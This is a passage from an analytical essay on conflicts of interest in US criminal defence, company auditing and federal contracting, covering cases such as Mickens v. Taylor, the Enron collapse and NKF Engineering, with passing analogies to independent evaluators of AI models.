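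Even so, Sullivan's burden was lighter than the one most defendants face when they complain about their lawyers. Under the ordinary test from *Strickland v. Washington* (1984), a defendant must show that the lawyer's work fell below professional norms and that competent work had a reasonable probability of changing the outcome (Herbert 2003, *Off the Beaten Path*). For a conflict claim, the defendant need only point to a plausible alternative strategy that the lawyer gave up because of the conflict.

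One of Sullivan's co-defendants said he would have testified to rebut part of the janitor's account. To succeed on a conflict claim, Sullivan could argue that calling him was a reasonable option and that the lawyers decided against it to protect the co-defendant at his own trial. Under *Strickland*, Sullivan would also have to show a reasonable probability that the testimony would have changed the verdict.

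### A judge who should have asked

In *Mickens v. Taylor*, which the U.S. Supreme Court decided in 2002, the defence lawyer had previously represented the murder victim. A Virginia jury had sentenced Walter Mickens to death for killing 17-year-old Timothy Hall. Mickens's lead lawyer, Bryan Saunders, was representing Hall on assault and weapons charges when Hall was killed. A judge dismissed those charges on a Friday in April 1992 because Hall was dead, and the same judge appointed Saunders to defend Mickens the following Monday. At the Supreme Court hearing, Mickens's new lawyer pointed out that Saunders's name was three inches above the judge's note on the docket sheet. Saunders told neither Mickens nor his co-counsel that he had represented Hall. The connection came to light only because a clerk later released Hall's confidential file by mistake.

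Mickens argued that his conviction should be reversed automatically because the judge should have known of the potential conflict but did not ask about it. Five justices disagreed, and Justice Scalia reasoned that a judge's failure to ask does not make the conflict more likely to have affected the lawyer's work. Because no one had objected, Mickens had to prove an adverse effect, and the lower courts had found none. Scalia also read "actual conflict" to mean a conflict that affected the lawyer's performance, as opposed to "a mere theoretical division of loyalties". Under Marshall's definition, but not Scalia's, a lawyer can have an actual conflict and still do exactly what an unconflicted lawyer would have done.

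Justice Kennedy, who joined the majority, thought the facts showed why automatic reversal would be wrong. Mickens had insisted on testifying that he had never met Hall, so Saunders could not plausibly have argued that the two had consensual sex before the killing. Saunders's co-counsel, who owed Hall no duty, had also advised against attacking Hall's character. Justice Stevens, in dissent, questioned whether Mickens would have told the same story to a different lawyer. Clients often lie at first and admit embarrassing facts only to a lawyer they trust, and Saunders was concealing something that would have destroyed that trust. Consent mattered because Mickens was eligible for the death penalty only if the jury found forcible sodomy.

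Justice Souter argued in dissent that a judge who learns of a risk before the trial must deal with it then, whether the warning came from a lawyer or a docket sheet. Under the majority's rule, a judge who overlooks an obvious conflict suffers no consequence as long as the lawyer also keeps quiet. Scalia replied that judges do not need the threat of reversal to follow the law. Justice Breyer, joined by Justice Ginsburg, would have reversed automatically because appointing the victim's lawyer was "egregious on its face" and the court itself had created the conflict.

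Scalia was right that what the judge knew does not change what Saunders did. A better reason to treat *Holloway* differently is that the lawyer objected. A lawyer who asks for separate counsel knows what the clients have said in private, whereas a judge reading a docket sheet can usually only guess. But this reason is weak when the tie is as plain as it was in *Mickens*. Herbert also criticised the majority for misreading *Wood v. Georgia* (1981), in which an employer's lawyer had defended three of its workers and may have sacrificed their interests to create a constitutional test case. The Court had then ordered a new hearing if there was an actual conflict, without separately requiring proof that the conflict had affected the lawyer's work. Virginia executed Mickens in June 2002.

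Courts also disagree about whether the lighter burden applies to conflicts arising from a lawyer's personal interests. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, has applied *Strickland* to conflicts that do not arise from representing several clients. Other courts have applied the *Sullivan* test to lawyers with a book deal, a romance with the prosecutor or a job with the prosecutor's office. That last tie is much like the offshore inspector's. In *Mickens*, the U.S. Supreme Court doubted that *Sullivan* supported such wide use but did not settle the question. These cases are therefore an imperfect guide for auditors, whose conflicts more often involve money or future work than rival clients.

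### Removing a lawyer before the trial

Prosecutors accused Mark Wheat of storing and distributing marijuana for a large drug ring in California. Two court days before his trial, Wheat asked to have Eugene Iredale represent him. Iredale had just won an acquittal on drug charges for one of the ring's alleged leaders, Juvenal Gomez-Barajas. He also represented Javier Bravo, who had pleaded guilty to transporting marijuana. All three clients agreed to waive any conflict.

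The prosecution objected that it planned to call Bravo as a witness against Wheat, and that Iredale could not ethically cross-examine his own client. It also argued that Wheat might have to testify against Gomez-Barajas if a plea deal on other charges fell through. The trial judge refused to let Iredale represent Wheat, and the jury convicted Wheat.

In *Wheat v. United States* (1988), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld, by five votes to four, a trial court's refusal to let a defendant use a lawyer who also represented others charged in the same conspiracy. Chief Justice Rehnquist accepted that courts should presume in favour of the defendant's choice of lawyer, but held that "a serious potential for conflict" can overcome the presumption. Judges must decide before the trial, when nobody knows exactly what the witnesses will say, and one unexpected document can put two clients' interests in conflict.

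Rehnquist did not think the waivers settled the matter. Courts have their own interest in trials that are fair and look fair, and a lawyer eager to get waivers may explain the risks less carefully. Trial judges also faced complaints whichever way they ruled, because some appeals courts were willing to hear defendants who had waived a conflict and later objected to it.

Marshall, again in dissent, largely accepted this standard but thought that Wheat's case fell far short of it. Bravo had never heard of Wheat before the legal proceedings. The prosecutor arranged for Bravo to testify only after learning that Wheat wanted Iredale, and Bravo's testimony did not mention Wheat. Marshall suspected that the prosecutor had manufactured the conflict to keep out a formidable opponent. He added that the judge could simply have let Wheat keep his existing lawyer and add Iredale, as Wheat was willing to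 do, and barred Iredale from cross-examining Bravo.

Marshall's argument seems stronger on these facts. The majority acknowledged that prosecutors might manufacture conflicts but relied on trial judges to notice. Any rule that disqualifies people for potential conflicts gives someone who fears a capable assessor a reason to create or exaggerate a conflict.

Removing a lawyer unnecessarily can also undo a conviction. In *United States v. Gonzalez-Lopez*, the Court ruled that wrongly denying a defendant's chosen lawyer requires reversal, even if the trial was otherwise fair (Totenberg, 2006). It reasoned, much as it had in *Holloway*, that nobody can know what the missing lawyer would have done differently. But *Wheat* gives judges so much latitude over conflicts that an appeals court will seldom call a removal wrongful.

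### A prosecutor with a private client

*Young v. United States ex rel. Vuitton* (1987) involved a conflict of interest on the prosecution's side. A court had ordered several people to stop infringing the trademark of the leather goods company Louis Vuitton. When the company's lawyers found evidence of further violations, a judge appointed those lawyers to prosecute the offenders for criminal contempt. The defendants objected before the trial, but the judge let the lawyers continue, and they won convictions.

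The Supreme Court reversed. It had said in *Marshall v. Jerrico* that prosecutors need not be as disinterested as judges, but these prosecutors also owed loyalty to a company with a stake in the outcome. They might pursue a weak case because it helped their client, or offer a lenient bargain in return for concessions in a civil dispute. The Court therefore held that if a court order benefits a party, that party's lawyers may not prosecute violations of the order. It relied on its power to supervise the federal courts, so it did not have to decide whether the arrangement was unconstitutional.

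The justices disagreed about whether the defendants had to show harm. Justice Brennan and three others would have reversed in every such case, because a prosecutor decides whom to investigate, what to charge and which bargains to offer, and much of this never reaches the trial record. They also thought that an interested prosecutor damages public confidence in the courts. Justice Powell and two others would have sent the case back to find out whether the error was harmless. Justice Scalia voted to reverse because he thought judges have no power to appoint prosecutors, and Justice White would have upheld the convictions. The Court therefore reversed the convictions in *Young* without deciding whether the error was harmless, but only four justices endorsed automatic reversal as a rule.

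### Before the work and after it

The table sets out what each case requires.

| Case | Who knew of the risk before trial | When the objection came | What must be proved | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Wheat* | Judge and both sides | Before trial, from the prosecution | A serious potential for conflict | Judge may keep the lawyer out, despite waivers |
| *Holloway* | Defence lawyer and judge | Before trial, from the defence | That the judge neither appointed separate lawyers nor looked into the risk | Automatic reversal |
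| *Sullivan* | Defence lawyers; judge had no reason to know | Only after conviction | An actual conflict that adversely affected the lawyer's work | Reversal, with prejudice presumed |
| *Mickens* | Defence lawyer; judge should have known | Only after conviction | The same as in *Sullivan* | The same as in *Sullivan* |
| *Young* | Judge and both sides | Before trial, from the defence | That the prosecutor represented an interested party; justices split on harm | Reversal |
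| *Strickland* | No conflict involved | None needed at trial | Poor work and a reasonable probability of a different outcome | Reversal |

In general, a serious possibility of a conflict is enough to remove a lawyer before the trial, but a defendant who first complains afterwards must show that the conflict affected the lawyer's work. One reason is that a retrial requires finding the witnesses again and may fail to convict someone who is guilty. Another is that before the trial a court can only predict how a conflict will affect the lawyer's work, while afterwards it can examine the record, although *Holloway* shows how much the record can leave out.

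In *Holloway*, the Court overturned the result of a finished trial because of a possible conflict, without requiring the defendants to prove harm. This is consistent with the rule that applies before a trial, because the defender had raised the problem when new lawyers could still have taken over, and the judge ignored him. If the defendants then had to prove harm, a judge could ignore any objection and leave them with a task that is often impossible. Automatic reversal protects the pretrial rule by making the response depend on when someone warned the judge, even if the appeals court rules after the trial.

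Shepard (2008), in *The Case Against Automatic Reversal of Structural Errors*, argues that this remedy has diminished the right to a lawyer without conflicts. This could happen because judges who know that recognising a violation will force a retrial have a reason to recognise fewer of them. One alternative is to presume harm but let the other side rebut it. Powell would have done this in *Holloway*, and Justice Fortas proposed something similar for the arbitrator in *Commonwealth Coatings*. A rebuttable presumption would have required Virginia to explain why Saunders's tie to the victim made no difference, though Mickens might still have lost given the lower court's findings.

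The rules work worst when the lawyer hides the conflict. Mickens could not object to a tie he did not know about, so Saunders's silence left him with the heavier burden of proof. In *Commonwealth Coatings*, by contrast, the court set aside the award because the arbitrator had not disclosed his tie. A system that is strict beforehand and lenient afterwards, whether for defence lawyers or for certifiers of AI models, depends on people disclosing their ties while there is still time to object. Unless concealment is itself penalised, people with the most to hide have good reason to keep quiet until the work is done.

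## Company auditors: independence in appearance as a legal duty

US securities law requires publicly traded companies to file accounts audited by an independent accountant, whom the company chooses and pays. Unlike a defence lawyer, who owes loyalty to the client, the auditor owes it to the shareholders, lenders and potential investors who will rely on the accounts. The law tolerates this conflict of interest, which is present in every audit, but is strict about most others.

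### A duty to outsiders

The best-known American statement of this duty comes from a tax dispute. In a routine audit in the 1970s, the Internal Revenue Service found that the oil company Amerada Hess had made questionable payments of $7,830, and it opened a criminal investigation. It demanded the papers in which the company's auditor, Arthur Young & Co., had estimated how much extra tax Amerada might have to pay. Such papers show where a tax return is weakest, and Amerada told the auditor not to hand them over. An appeals court ruled that they deserved protection similar to that of a lawyer's working papers.

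In *United States v. Arthur Young* (1984), a unanimous U.S. Supreme Court distinguished auditors from lawyers. Chief Justice Burger wrote that a lawyer presents the client's case in the best possible light, while an auditor is a "public watchdog" who owes ultimate allegiance to creditors, shareholders and the investing public. He added in a footnote that accurate accounts are not enough. The public must also perceive them as accurate, and will do so only if it sees the auditor as independent.

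The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, reasons in much the same way. It argues that investors who do not believe an auditor is independent will take little confidence from the auditor's opinion and be far less likely to invest. Appearances arguably matter more for auditors than for judges, because an audit opinion is of little use if nobody believes it, whereas a judgment settles a dispute even if the loser distrusts the judge.

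### How the SEC's rule works

Under the general test in Rule 2-01 of the SEC's *Qualifications and Reports of Accountants*, the SEC will not recognise an auditor as independent if the auditor is incapable of objective and impartial judgment, or if a reasonable investor who knew all the relevant facts would think so. An unbiased auditor can therefore still fail the test on the second ground.

Four principles guide the SEC in applying this test. It considers whether a relationship or service:

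- gives the auditor and the client a shared or conflicting interest;
- leaves the auditor checking its own work;
- has the auditor acting as the client's manager or employee;
- makes the auditor an advocate for the client.

For example, a firm that designs a company's accounting system and then audits the figures it produces is checking its own work.

The rule then lists ties that make a firm not independent, whatever effect they had on the audit. The main ones are below.

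| Tie to the audited company | Whose tie counts against the firm |
|---|---|
| Any direct investment, or a material indirect one | The firm, its "covered persons", and their spouses and dependants |
| More than 5% of the company's shares | Any partner or professional employee, their spouses and dependants, and close family of covered persons |
| Most loans to or from the company | The firm, covered persons, and their spouses and dependants |
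| A job in accounting or overseeing financial reporting | Close family of covered persons, including parents, siblings and adult children |
| A fee that depends on a result, or a commission | The firm |
| Bookkeeping, valuation, legal work and other banned services | The firm |

Covered persons include the audit team and the people who supervise it or influence its pay. They also include partners and managers who have spent ten or more hours on other services for the client, and every partner in the office where the lead audit partner mainly works on the audit. A partner in that office who has never met the client can therefore impair the whole firm's independence by buying one share, while a junior accountant in another city with no connection to the audit can own a few shares without impairing it.

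For auditors, an investment includes bonds as well as shares, so the debentures that Judge Barbier was allowed to keep would have disqualified an auditor. The ban on result-based fees addresses much the same temptation that the Ohio mayor faced when he received $12 for each conviction.

The rule allows for some honest mistakes. A firm can remain independent despite an individual's breach if that person did not know about the circumstances that caused it, the firm had an adequate system for catching such breaches, and it corrected this one promptly. Someone who inherits shares in a client has up to thirty days to sell them.

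The list omits the audit fee. A partner may not own even one $50 share in a company that pays the firm $20 million a year for its audit, although losing the client would hurt the partner far more than a fall in the share price. Leaving out the fee resembles the rule of necessity for judges, since somebody has to pay auditors and any firm the company hired would have the same interest. But the necessity arises because companies hire their own auditors. A regulator or stock exchange could choose the auditor instead and charge the company.

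### Enron and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act

In 2000 the SEC proposed tight limits on the consulting auditors could sell to their audit clients, and several large accounting firms fought the proposal. The SEC settled for narrower limits and required companies to publish what they paid their auditors. Enron, a Texas energy company, therefore disclosed in 2001 that in 2000 it had paid Arthur Andersen $25 million for its audit and $27 million for other work.

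According to an internal email from February 2001, Andersen's own partners discussed whether the size of Enron's fees would make the firm look less independent. They could foresee fees of $100 million a year, and they kept the client. Later that year Enron admitted that it had overstated its profits since 1997, and it filed for bankruptcy in December. A jury convicted Andersen in 2002 of obstructing justice after its staff destroyed Enron documents, and the firm stopped auditing public companies. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but the firm did not recover.

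Nobody can say how much the consulting money affected Andersen's judgment. Even without it, the firm would have risked losing $25 million a year in audit fees by upsetting Enron's managers. Researchers have since tried to measure whether consulting fees make auditors more lenient, but Congress acted without waiting for their results.

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 banned auditors from selling certain services to their audit clients, including bookkeeping, designing financial information systems, valuations, actuarial work, internal auditing, management, investment banking and legal services. Auditors may still sell tax advice and other permitted services if the client's audit committee approves them in advance. The Act put this committee, made up of directors independent of management, in charge of hiring and paying the auditor. It also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board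 (PCAOB) to set standards for auditors and inspect their work.

The partner who leads an audit and the partner who reviews it must now hand over to someone else after five years. The Act also introduced a one-year cooling-off period, which bars an accounting firm from auditing a company if the company's chief executive or one of its top finance officers worked on its audit at that firm within the past year. Enron's chief accounting officer had come from Andersen. The person who moved keeps the new job, but the rule still discourages companies from offering such jobs, since a company that hires someone from its auditor too soon has to find a new firm.

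Auditors must also report possible conflicts before anyone has shown that they matter. PCAOB Rule 3526 requires a firm to tell the audit committee in writing about every relationship with the company or its financial managers that "may reasonably be thought to bear on independence", and to discuss the possible effects with the committee. The firm must do this before taking on a new client and at least once a year afterwards. The committee can dismiss the auditor over what it learns, but it cannot waive Rule 2-01.

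### An audit with no proven error

Ernst & Young audited the Californian software company PeopleSoft from 1994 to 1999. The SEC's *In the Matter of Ernst & Young LLP* (2004), a decision by its chief administrative law judge, Brenda Murray, held that the firm had not been independent in any of those six years. None of the charges alleged an error in PeopleSoft's accounts.

Ernst & Young's tax group had a computer program for managing employees posted abroad. In 1994 it licensed development tools from PeopleSoft, one of the firm's audit clients, to build a version that worked inside PeopleSoft's personnel software. Ernst & Young agreed to pay PeopleSoft 15% of each licence fee, with a minimum of $300,000 in royalties overall, and gave it some control over pricing and quality. Only three customers bought licences.

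Ernst & Young's consultants earned about $425 million between 1995 and 1999 from installing PeopleSoft's software for other companies, while the firm's fees for auditing PeopleSoft over six years came to less than $1.7 million. Ernst & Young and PeopleSoft shared confidential customer information and pursued customers together. In January 1999 a PeopleSoft manager told sales staff that Ernst & Young had to help close seven to ten healthcare deals within 45 days to reach its own targets.

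The SEC's rules already banned direct business relationships between auditors and clients, except where the auditor was an ordinary customer, such as one buying bread from a supermarket it audits. Murray found that Ernst & Young was not an ordinary customer for the software tools, because it built them into a product it sold to others. Installing PeopleSoft's software was acceptable in itself, but the joint selling was not. She relied on an earlier SEC decision that a properly conducted audit does not prove the auditor was independent.

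Richard Frick, the partner who signed the audits, did not learn of the licensing deal until April 1999, so the royalties cannot have swayed his judgment in the earlier audits. Murray still held the firm responsible and found it reckless of Frick to certify its independence without knowing what its other departments were doing. Judge Collins similarly violated the general test while he had forgotten his university's interest. Murray's ruling on this point looks harsh as a rule about bias, but it makes more sense as a rule about truthful reporting, since investors had relied on Frick's statement that the whole firm was independent. The consulting was more likely to influence Frick, because he knew about it and the firm's partners shared in its pooled revenues.

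Ernst & Young's expert argued that no investor, analyst or journalist had questioned the firm's independence. Murray replied that most of the evidence was in private emails and documents, and that the reasonable investor in the test knows all the facts. The expert had a point, since a tie nobody knows about does not reduce anyone's confidence at the time. But if only publicly known ties counted, firms would have a reason to hide the worst ones. Another of the firm's experts said that people familiar with the software industry would not attach much meaning to words like "partner" and "alliance". Murray said the test does not depend on specialists' views.

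The firm also called the rules too vague to follow. Murray pointed out that the firm had promised in a 1995 court settlement to obey the same rule on business relationships. Its internal checks had been weak. Its senior independence expert, a former chief accountant of the SEC, approved the licence after two or three phone calls of about twenty minutes each. He did not read the agreement and relied on assurances from the partner who had started the project.

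Murray ordered Ernst & Young to give up $1,686,500, all of its audit fees from PeopleSoft for the six years, plus interest. She also required it to hire an outside consultant and suspended it from taking on new SEC-registered audit clients for six months. The firm had objected that even serious audit failures had not justified a firm-wide suspension. Carlino reports in *E&Y won't challenge client ban* that the firm called the sanctions harsh but accepted them. The fees it gave up were about 0.4% of what it had earned from installing PeopleSoft's software, so the suspension was probably the more serious penalty.

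### Consequences for the audited company

PeopleSoft had also broken the law by filing accounts that no independent accountant had audited. Murray held that Ernst & Young had caused these violations, and her order did not require PeopleSoft to have the six years audited again. But the SEC can treat such filings as deficient, and a company may then have to pay another firm to repeat the audits.

In 2013, Herbalife, which sells nutritional products, had to have its accounts for the previous three years audited again. A partner at its auditor, KPMG, had passed confidential information about clients to a friend who traded on it. KPMG resigned and withdrew its reports on the accounts, but said it had no reason to think the accounts were wrong. Herbalife's shareholders paid for a second audit by PwC, which found nothing that required a material change.

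The regulators do not insist on this every time. Under 2019 guidance from the PCAOB's staff, a firm that has broken an independence rule can sometimes finish the audit. It must conclude that it can still be objective and that a reasonable investor would agree, then explain the breach and its reasoning to the audit committee. The consequences of a breach can therefore depend on how serious it was, even though whether a fixed rule was broken does not. The Supreme Court separated breach from remedy in much the same way in *Liljeberg*. The weakness of the guidance is that the firm and the committee both have reasons to prefer the cheaper option of letting the firm finish.

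### Threats, safeguards and rotation

The code of the International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants relies more on the auditor's judgment. The auditor first identifies threats to independence, which can come from self-interest, reviewing one's own work, advocating for the client, becoming too familiar with the client, or intimidation. The auditor then asks whether a reasonable and informed third party would consider each threat acceptable. If not, the auditor must remove its cause, apply a safeguard such as a second reviewer, or decline the work.

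The code also contains some outright bans. Members of an audit team may not own shares in the client, for example. A firm that gets more than 15% of its total fees from one listed client for five years in a row must normally stop auditing it.

The threats-and-safeguards approach can cover ties that no rule-writer predicted, and it lets a small firm manage a minor conflict without losing the client. But under the code, the firm decides how serious its own conflict is. PeopleSoft's auditor already had a reviewer for such questions, but that reviewer got the facts from a partner with an interest in the answer. A safeguard works only if the person applying it can learn the facts and is willing to refuse.

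The European Union has applied stricter limits to listed companies, banks and insurers since 2016. Fees for permitted non-audit services may not exceed 70% of the average audit fee over the previous three years. A company that has paid an average of €10 million a year for its audit can buy at most €7 million of other services from the auditor in a year. Enron's payments to Andersen in 2000 would almost certainly have broken this cap. But Ernst & Young's $425 million came from other companies, so it would not have counted toward the cap.

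EU companies must also change audit firms after ten years. Member states can extend this to twenty years if the company puts the audit out to public tender, or twenty-four if it appoints two firms to audit jointly. The old firm may not audit the company again for four years. American law requires only the partners to change. The PCAOB consulted on rotating firms in 2011 but dropped the idea. Rotation limits how long a firm can hope to keep the audit fee, which Rule 2-01 does not do. But each new firm spends its first years learning the business, and the company may find it easier to mislead during that time.

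### Loosening the American rules

The SEC relaxed Rule 2-01 in October 2020. A student loan from an audit client no longer impairs the firm's independence if the borrower took it out before becoming a covered person. When an investment fund controls many companies, the auditor of one can now ignore its ties to another unless both companies are material to the fund. Firms also have up to six months to fix some breaches that arise only because a client has merged with another company.

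Jay Clayton, then the SEC's chairman, explained the reasons for the change in *Promoting An Effective Auditor Independence Framework* (2020). Clayton said strict rules are right in principle because even the appearance of improper influence can undermine confidence. But he said the old rules were limiting companies' choice of auditor, which could make their relationship with the auditor less arm's-length. This seems plausible, because a handful of firms audit most large companies. If ties rule out all but one of them, the audit committee can no longer threaten to hire a competitor. The Center for Audit Quality, an industry body, stressed that the general test had not changed (CAQ, 2021).

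The US House of Representatives voted in May 2025 to abolish the PCAOB and give its work to the SEC, but the Senate dropped the provision. In August 2025 the PCAOB delayed by a year a new standard on how audit firms control the quality of their work, including their compliance with independence rules. In June 2026 it proposed cutting some of the standard's requirements. According to Corso (2026), in *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*, the largest auditors would no longer have to hire an outside expert to evaluate their quality control. Bramwell (2026), in *SEC Approval of QC 1000 Amendments a 'Significant Milestone for the PCAOB'*, reports that the SEC approved the amended standard in November, to take effect on 15 December 2026.

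The PCAOB may also lose its separate independence rules. *The SEC may make audits less complicated*, Business Report's summary of a Wall Street Journal article, says that a senior SEC official wants the board to rely on the SEC's rules alone, because the two sets overlap and sometimes conflict. The SEC plans to start with informal guidance and may change the rules later. Critics fear that this will weaken safeguards.

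The SEC is setting up a group to investigate auditor misconduct, including breaches of independence, according to Mondaq's *SEC Chief Enforcement Accountant Confirms SEC To Staff New Enforcement Group*. It is doing so despite an 18% cut in its own staff, and after approving large cuts to the PCAOB's budget.

Regulators are also considering what to do about private equity funds that invest in accounting firms. Typically the fund buys into the tax and consulting business while accountants keep the audit partnership, and the two sides share staff and a brand. The fund may own or do business with companies that the partnership audits, and the partner who signs the audit may know as little about these ties as Frick knew about PeopleSoft's royalties. In Mondaq's *PCAOB Requests Public Comment On Strategic Priorities* (2026), a PCAOB board member asks how private equity deals affect auditors' independence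 and whether firms should have to disclose them. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants is examining the same issue, as Cohn (2026) reports in *AICPA weighs PE and tech impact on audit independence*.

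## Government contractors: conflicts that must be resolved before an award

US federal agencies hire private firms to write specifications, review bids and check other companies' work, and many of these firms also compete for government contracts. A firm has an organisational conflict of interest when its other work or interests could bias its advice to the government or give it an unfair advantage over rival bidders. The SEC gives company auditors a long list of forbidden ties, whereas the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the main rulebook for federal purchasing, relies more on the judgment of the contracting officer, who awards the contract. The officer must normally resolve any serious conflict before the award, while the agency can still choose another firm.

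### Three kinds of conflict

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), an arm of Congress that hears protests from losing bidders, sorted these conflicts into three kinds in *Aetna Government Health Plans* (1995): biased ground rules, unequal access to information and impaired objectivity. *Preventing Organizational Conflicts of Interest in Federal Acquisition* (2025), a proposed rule in the Federal Register, defines all three.

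Biased ground rules arise when a firm working on one government contract influences the requirements or selection criteria for another. For example, a firm that writes the specifications for a computer system could tilt them towards a product it sells. One solution is to keep the firm out of the later competition. GAO describes an Army task order to define the requirements for a programme called Uni-Comm. The order required the contractor to sign documents excluding it from competing for the Uni-Comm contract.

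A firm has unequal access to information when the government has given it non-public information that its rivals lack and that would help it win a contract. For instance, a contractor that helps an agency close out finished contracts might see another company's confidential prices.

Impaired objectivity is the kind of conflict most relevant to auditors and evaluators. It means that a firm has an incentive to give the government biased advice. One example in the proposed rule is a contractor that reviews its own, an affiliate's or a competitor's products for government approval. Another is a consultant who advises a regulator while working for a company the agency regulates. An AI evaluator that tested models for an agency while selling services to their developers would be in much the same position. The rule is right to include competitors' products, since a firm can be too harsh on a rival.

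In *Aetna*, a consultant that helped the Defense Department evaluate bids for a military health contract had the same parent company as one bidder's proposed subcontractor. GAO observed that an internal barrier between employees, usually called a firewall, does almost nothing about impaired objectivity, because the whole firm shares the incentive. Firewalls work better against unequal access, where the aim is to keep information from the people who write the bid.

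### Identifying a conflict and having to act on it

The FAR requires the contracting officer to identify and evaluate potential conflicts as early as possible, and to "avoid, neutralize, or mitigate" the significant ones before the award. An officer might avoid a conflict by redesigning the task to remove the need for subjective judgment, neutralize one by giving every bidder the same information, or mitigate one by requiring a firewall. Before refusing a firm the contract because of a conflict, the officer must explain why and let the firm respond.

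In *PAI Corp. v. United States* (2010), the Federal Circuit, which hears appeals in most federal contract disputes, explained how the two duties differ. An Energy Department office that transports nuclear weapons had awarded a support contract worth up to $95 million to Innovative Technology Partnerships. Innovative already held an audit and assessment contract with the office, and it planned to use the existing contractor, Wackenhut, as a subcontractor. A losing bidder, PAI, complained that both firms had seen non-public information. It argued that the contracting officer should have written a plan to neutralise every conflict, including potential and apparent ones.

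The court disagreed, holding that an officer must look into any potential conflict but needs to mitigate only significant ones, and that only those require a written analysis. The officer had found that the winner's inside information went out of date quickly. Wackenhut's inside information had no bearing on two of the three sample tasks in the competition, and for the third, information the department had released to everyone offset the advantage. The court added that a firm does not gain an unfair advantage merely by having worked for the agency before.

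*PAI* defines a significant potential conflict as one that gives a bidder a substantial and unfair competitive advantage through information that others may not have. That definition suits unequal access to information but is little help with impaired objectivity, because a firm can win a contract fairly and then be too lenient with a company it hopes to work for.

An agency can also waive the conflict rules, but the waiver must be in writing, describe the conflict, and be approved by the agency head or a senior delegate. Wifcon, a website about federal contracting, reproduces GAO's account of a waiver in a competition for Education Department computer services. Someone with access to information from a contract to independently check another company's work had later helped a bidder, SRA. According to the waiver analysis, any effect on the competition "was not significant". GAO mainly checks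 that a waiver followed the proper procedure, so a waiver can sometimes save an award that would otherwise fail.

### Hard facts and appearances

Losing bidders have a motive to find conflicts, so courts require them to produce "hard facts". The phrase comes from the Federal Circuit's *CACI, Inc.-Federal v. United States* (1983). The Justice Department's Antitrust Division was about to award a data-processing contract to Sterling Systems. Sterling's vice president, Robert Stevens, had run the division's computing group until 1980 and was in charge of Sterling's bid. Four of the five people who scored the technical proposals had worked with Stevens or knew him socially, and two of them had discussed jobs at Sterling with him. CACI, a rival bidder, sued, and a trial judge blocked the award.

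The appeals court reversed this decision. It found that the job discussions had been exploratory, had never covered salary, and had ended more than 16 months before the department invited bids. The committee had also given CACI's technical proposal the highest score, without seeing the final prices, and CACI had lost on cost. The court said the trial judge had inferred wrongdoing from "suspicion and innuendo, not on hard facts".

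In *NKF Engineering, Inc. v. United States* (1986), the Federal Circuit upheld a disqualification without proof of wrongdoing. Yip Park, a Navy official, chaired the panel overseeing the choice of an engineering contractor. He knew that two bidders, NKF and Weidlinger, had nearly identical technical rankings but that NKF was over $2.5 million more expensive. While still in the post, he took a consulting job with NKF. NKF's president had asked him to check with the Navy that this would not create a conflict, and Park falsely said the Navy's lawyers had approved.

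When the Navy asked for final offers, NKF cut its price by a third, from $16.7 million to $11.2 million. No other bidder cut its price by more than 19%. The panel recommended NKF, but Navy officials disqualified it, and the appeals court found the disqualification reasonable "whether or not inside information was actually passed". The cut may have had an innocent explanation, because the Navy had changed the work to put more weight on a cheaper technical area and had told NKF that its costs needed another look. But the Navy noted that NKF had cut its price by only about 13% in a similar earlier competition.

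The two decisions differ on whether an appearance of impropriety can disqualify a bidder. *CACI* says that the opportunity for impropriety and the appearance of it were not a proper basis for blocking the award. The trial judge in *NKF* took this to mean that an appearance alone can never disqualify a bidder. The appeals court replied that *CACI* applies only when the facts do not support even an appearance of impropriety. Judge Miller agreed that NKF should lose but saw no need to decide whether an appearance is enough, because this case combined a possible conflict with an unusual bid. Miller's narrower reasoning seems better, since a suspicious price is some evidence that Park passed on what he knew.

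The results in *CACI* and *NKF* are easier to reconcile because the court deferred to the agency both times. In *CACI* a rival wanted the bidder excluded and the agency was content with its choice, whereas in *NKF* the agency itself wanted the bidder excluded. An appearance of impropriety can therefore justify an agency in excluding a firm, but it rarely allows a competitor to force the exclusion. This is consistent with *PAI*, under which officers do not have to mitigate conflicts that are merely apparent.

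Agencies still use this power. In a 2024 case described in SmallGovCon's *Apparent Conflict*, the Navy excluded Raytheon from a competition to develop defences against radar-guided missiles because the company employed a retired Navy technical expert. The Court of Federal Claims, the trial court for these disputes, applied the *NKF* standard and upheld the exclusion. But GAO held in *NES Government Services, Inc.; Urgent Care, Inc* (1991) that an officer could not disqualify a firm for an appearance of impropriety when the agency's own investigation had dispelled the suspicion.

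### Presumed harm and deference to the agency

Once a protester has used hard facts to show a significant conflict, GAO presumes that the conflict harmed the competition, unless the agency adequately mitigated it or the record affirmatively shows that it did no harm. The protester does not have to prove that anyone was biased. This burden is lighter than the one criminal defendants bear under *Sullivan*, and the rule is closer to the rebuttable presumption that Justice Fortas proposed for arbitrators.

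Protesters often lose before they reach this presumption, because courts defer to the contracting officer on whether a conflict is significant and whether the mitigation is good enough. The Federal Circuit's *Axiom Resource Management, Inc. v. United States* (2009) shows how far this deference goes. The Defense Department's health programme had hired Lockheed for management support, and the officer recognised that the work might give Lockheed inside information if it later bid to provide health care under the programme. The officer accepted Lockheed's mitigation plan, and the programme barred Lockheed from those later bids. Axiom, a rival, protested three times to GAO and then sued.

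The trial judge did not trust the officer to enforce the plan and proposed that the Army's auditors report to the court on it every year. The government said it would rather lose the contract than accept this supervision, so the judge blocked the contract's renewal. The appeals court reversed because the officer's decision had not been arbitrary or capricious, which is the standard for overturning most agency decisions. It also said that courts should presume officials do their duty, and accepted that the officer could wait to address some possible conflicts until Lockheed bid for other work.

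An agency that has just chosen a contractor has its own reasons to think the mitigation plan is working. The trial judge's proposal would have had someone else check whether it was, although it is sensible to stop courts from running contracts. The judge had once said that the only problem with Lockheed's mitigation efforts was that they were voluntary, but all sides later agreed that the government could take legal action if Lockheed broke the plan.

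### Judging a future affiliate's bid

In a dispute over an Army hospital at Fort Benning, Georgia, GAO and the courts disagreed about which safeguards were good enough (*Turner Construction Co., Inc. v. United States*, Federal Circuit, 2011). The Army had hired a joint venture to draw up the hospital's design requirements and help review the bids. One of the partners, HSMM, belonged to AECOM, which was also negotiating, on and off, to buy Ellerbe Becket, the designer on Turner Construction's bid.

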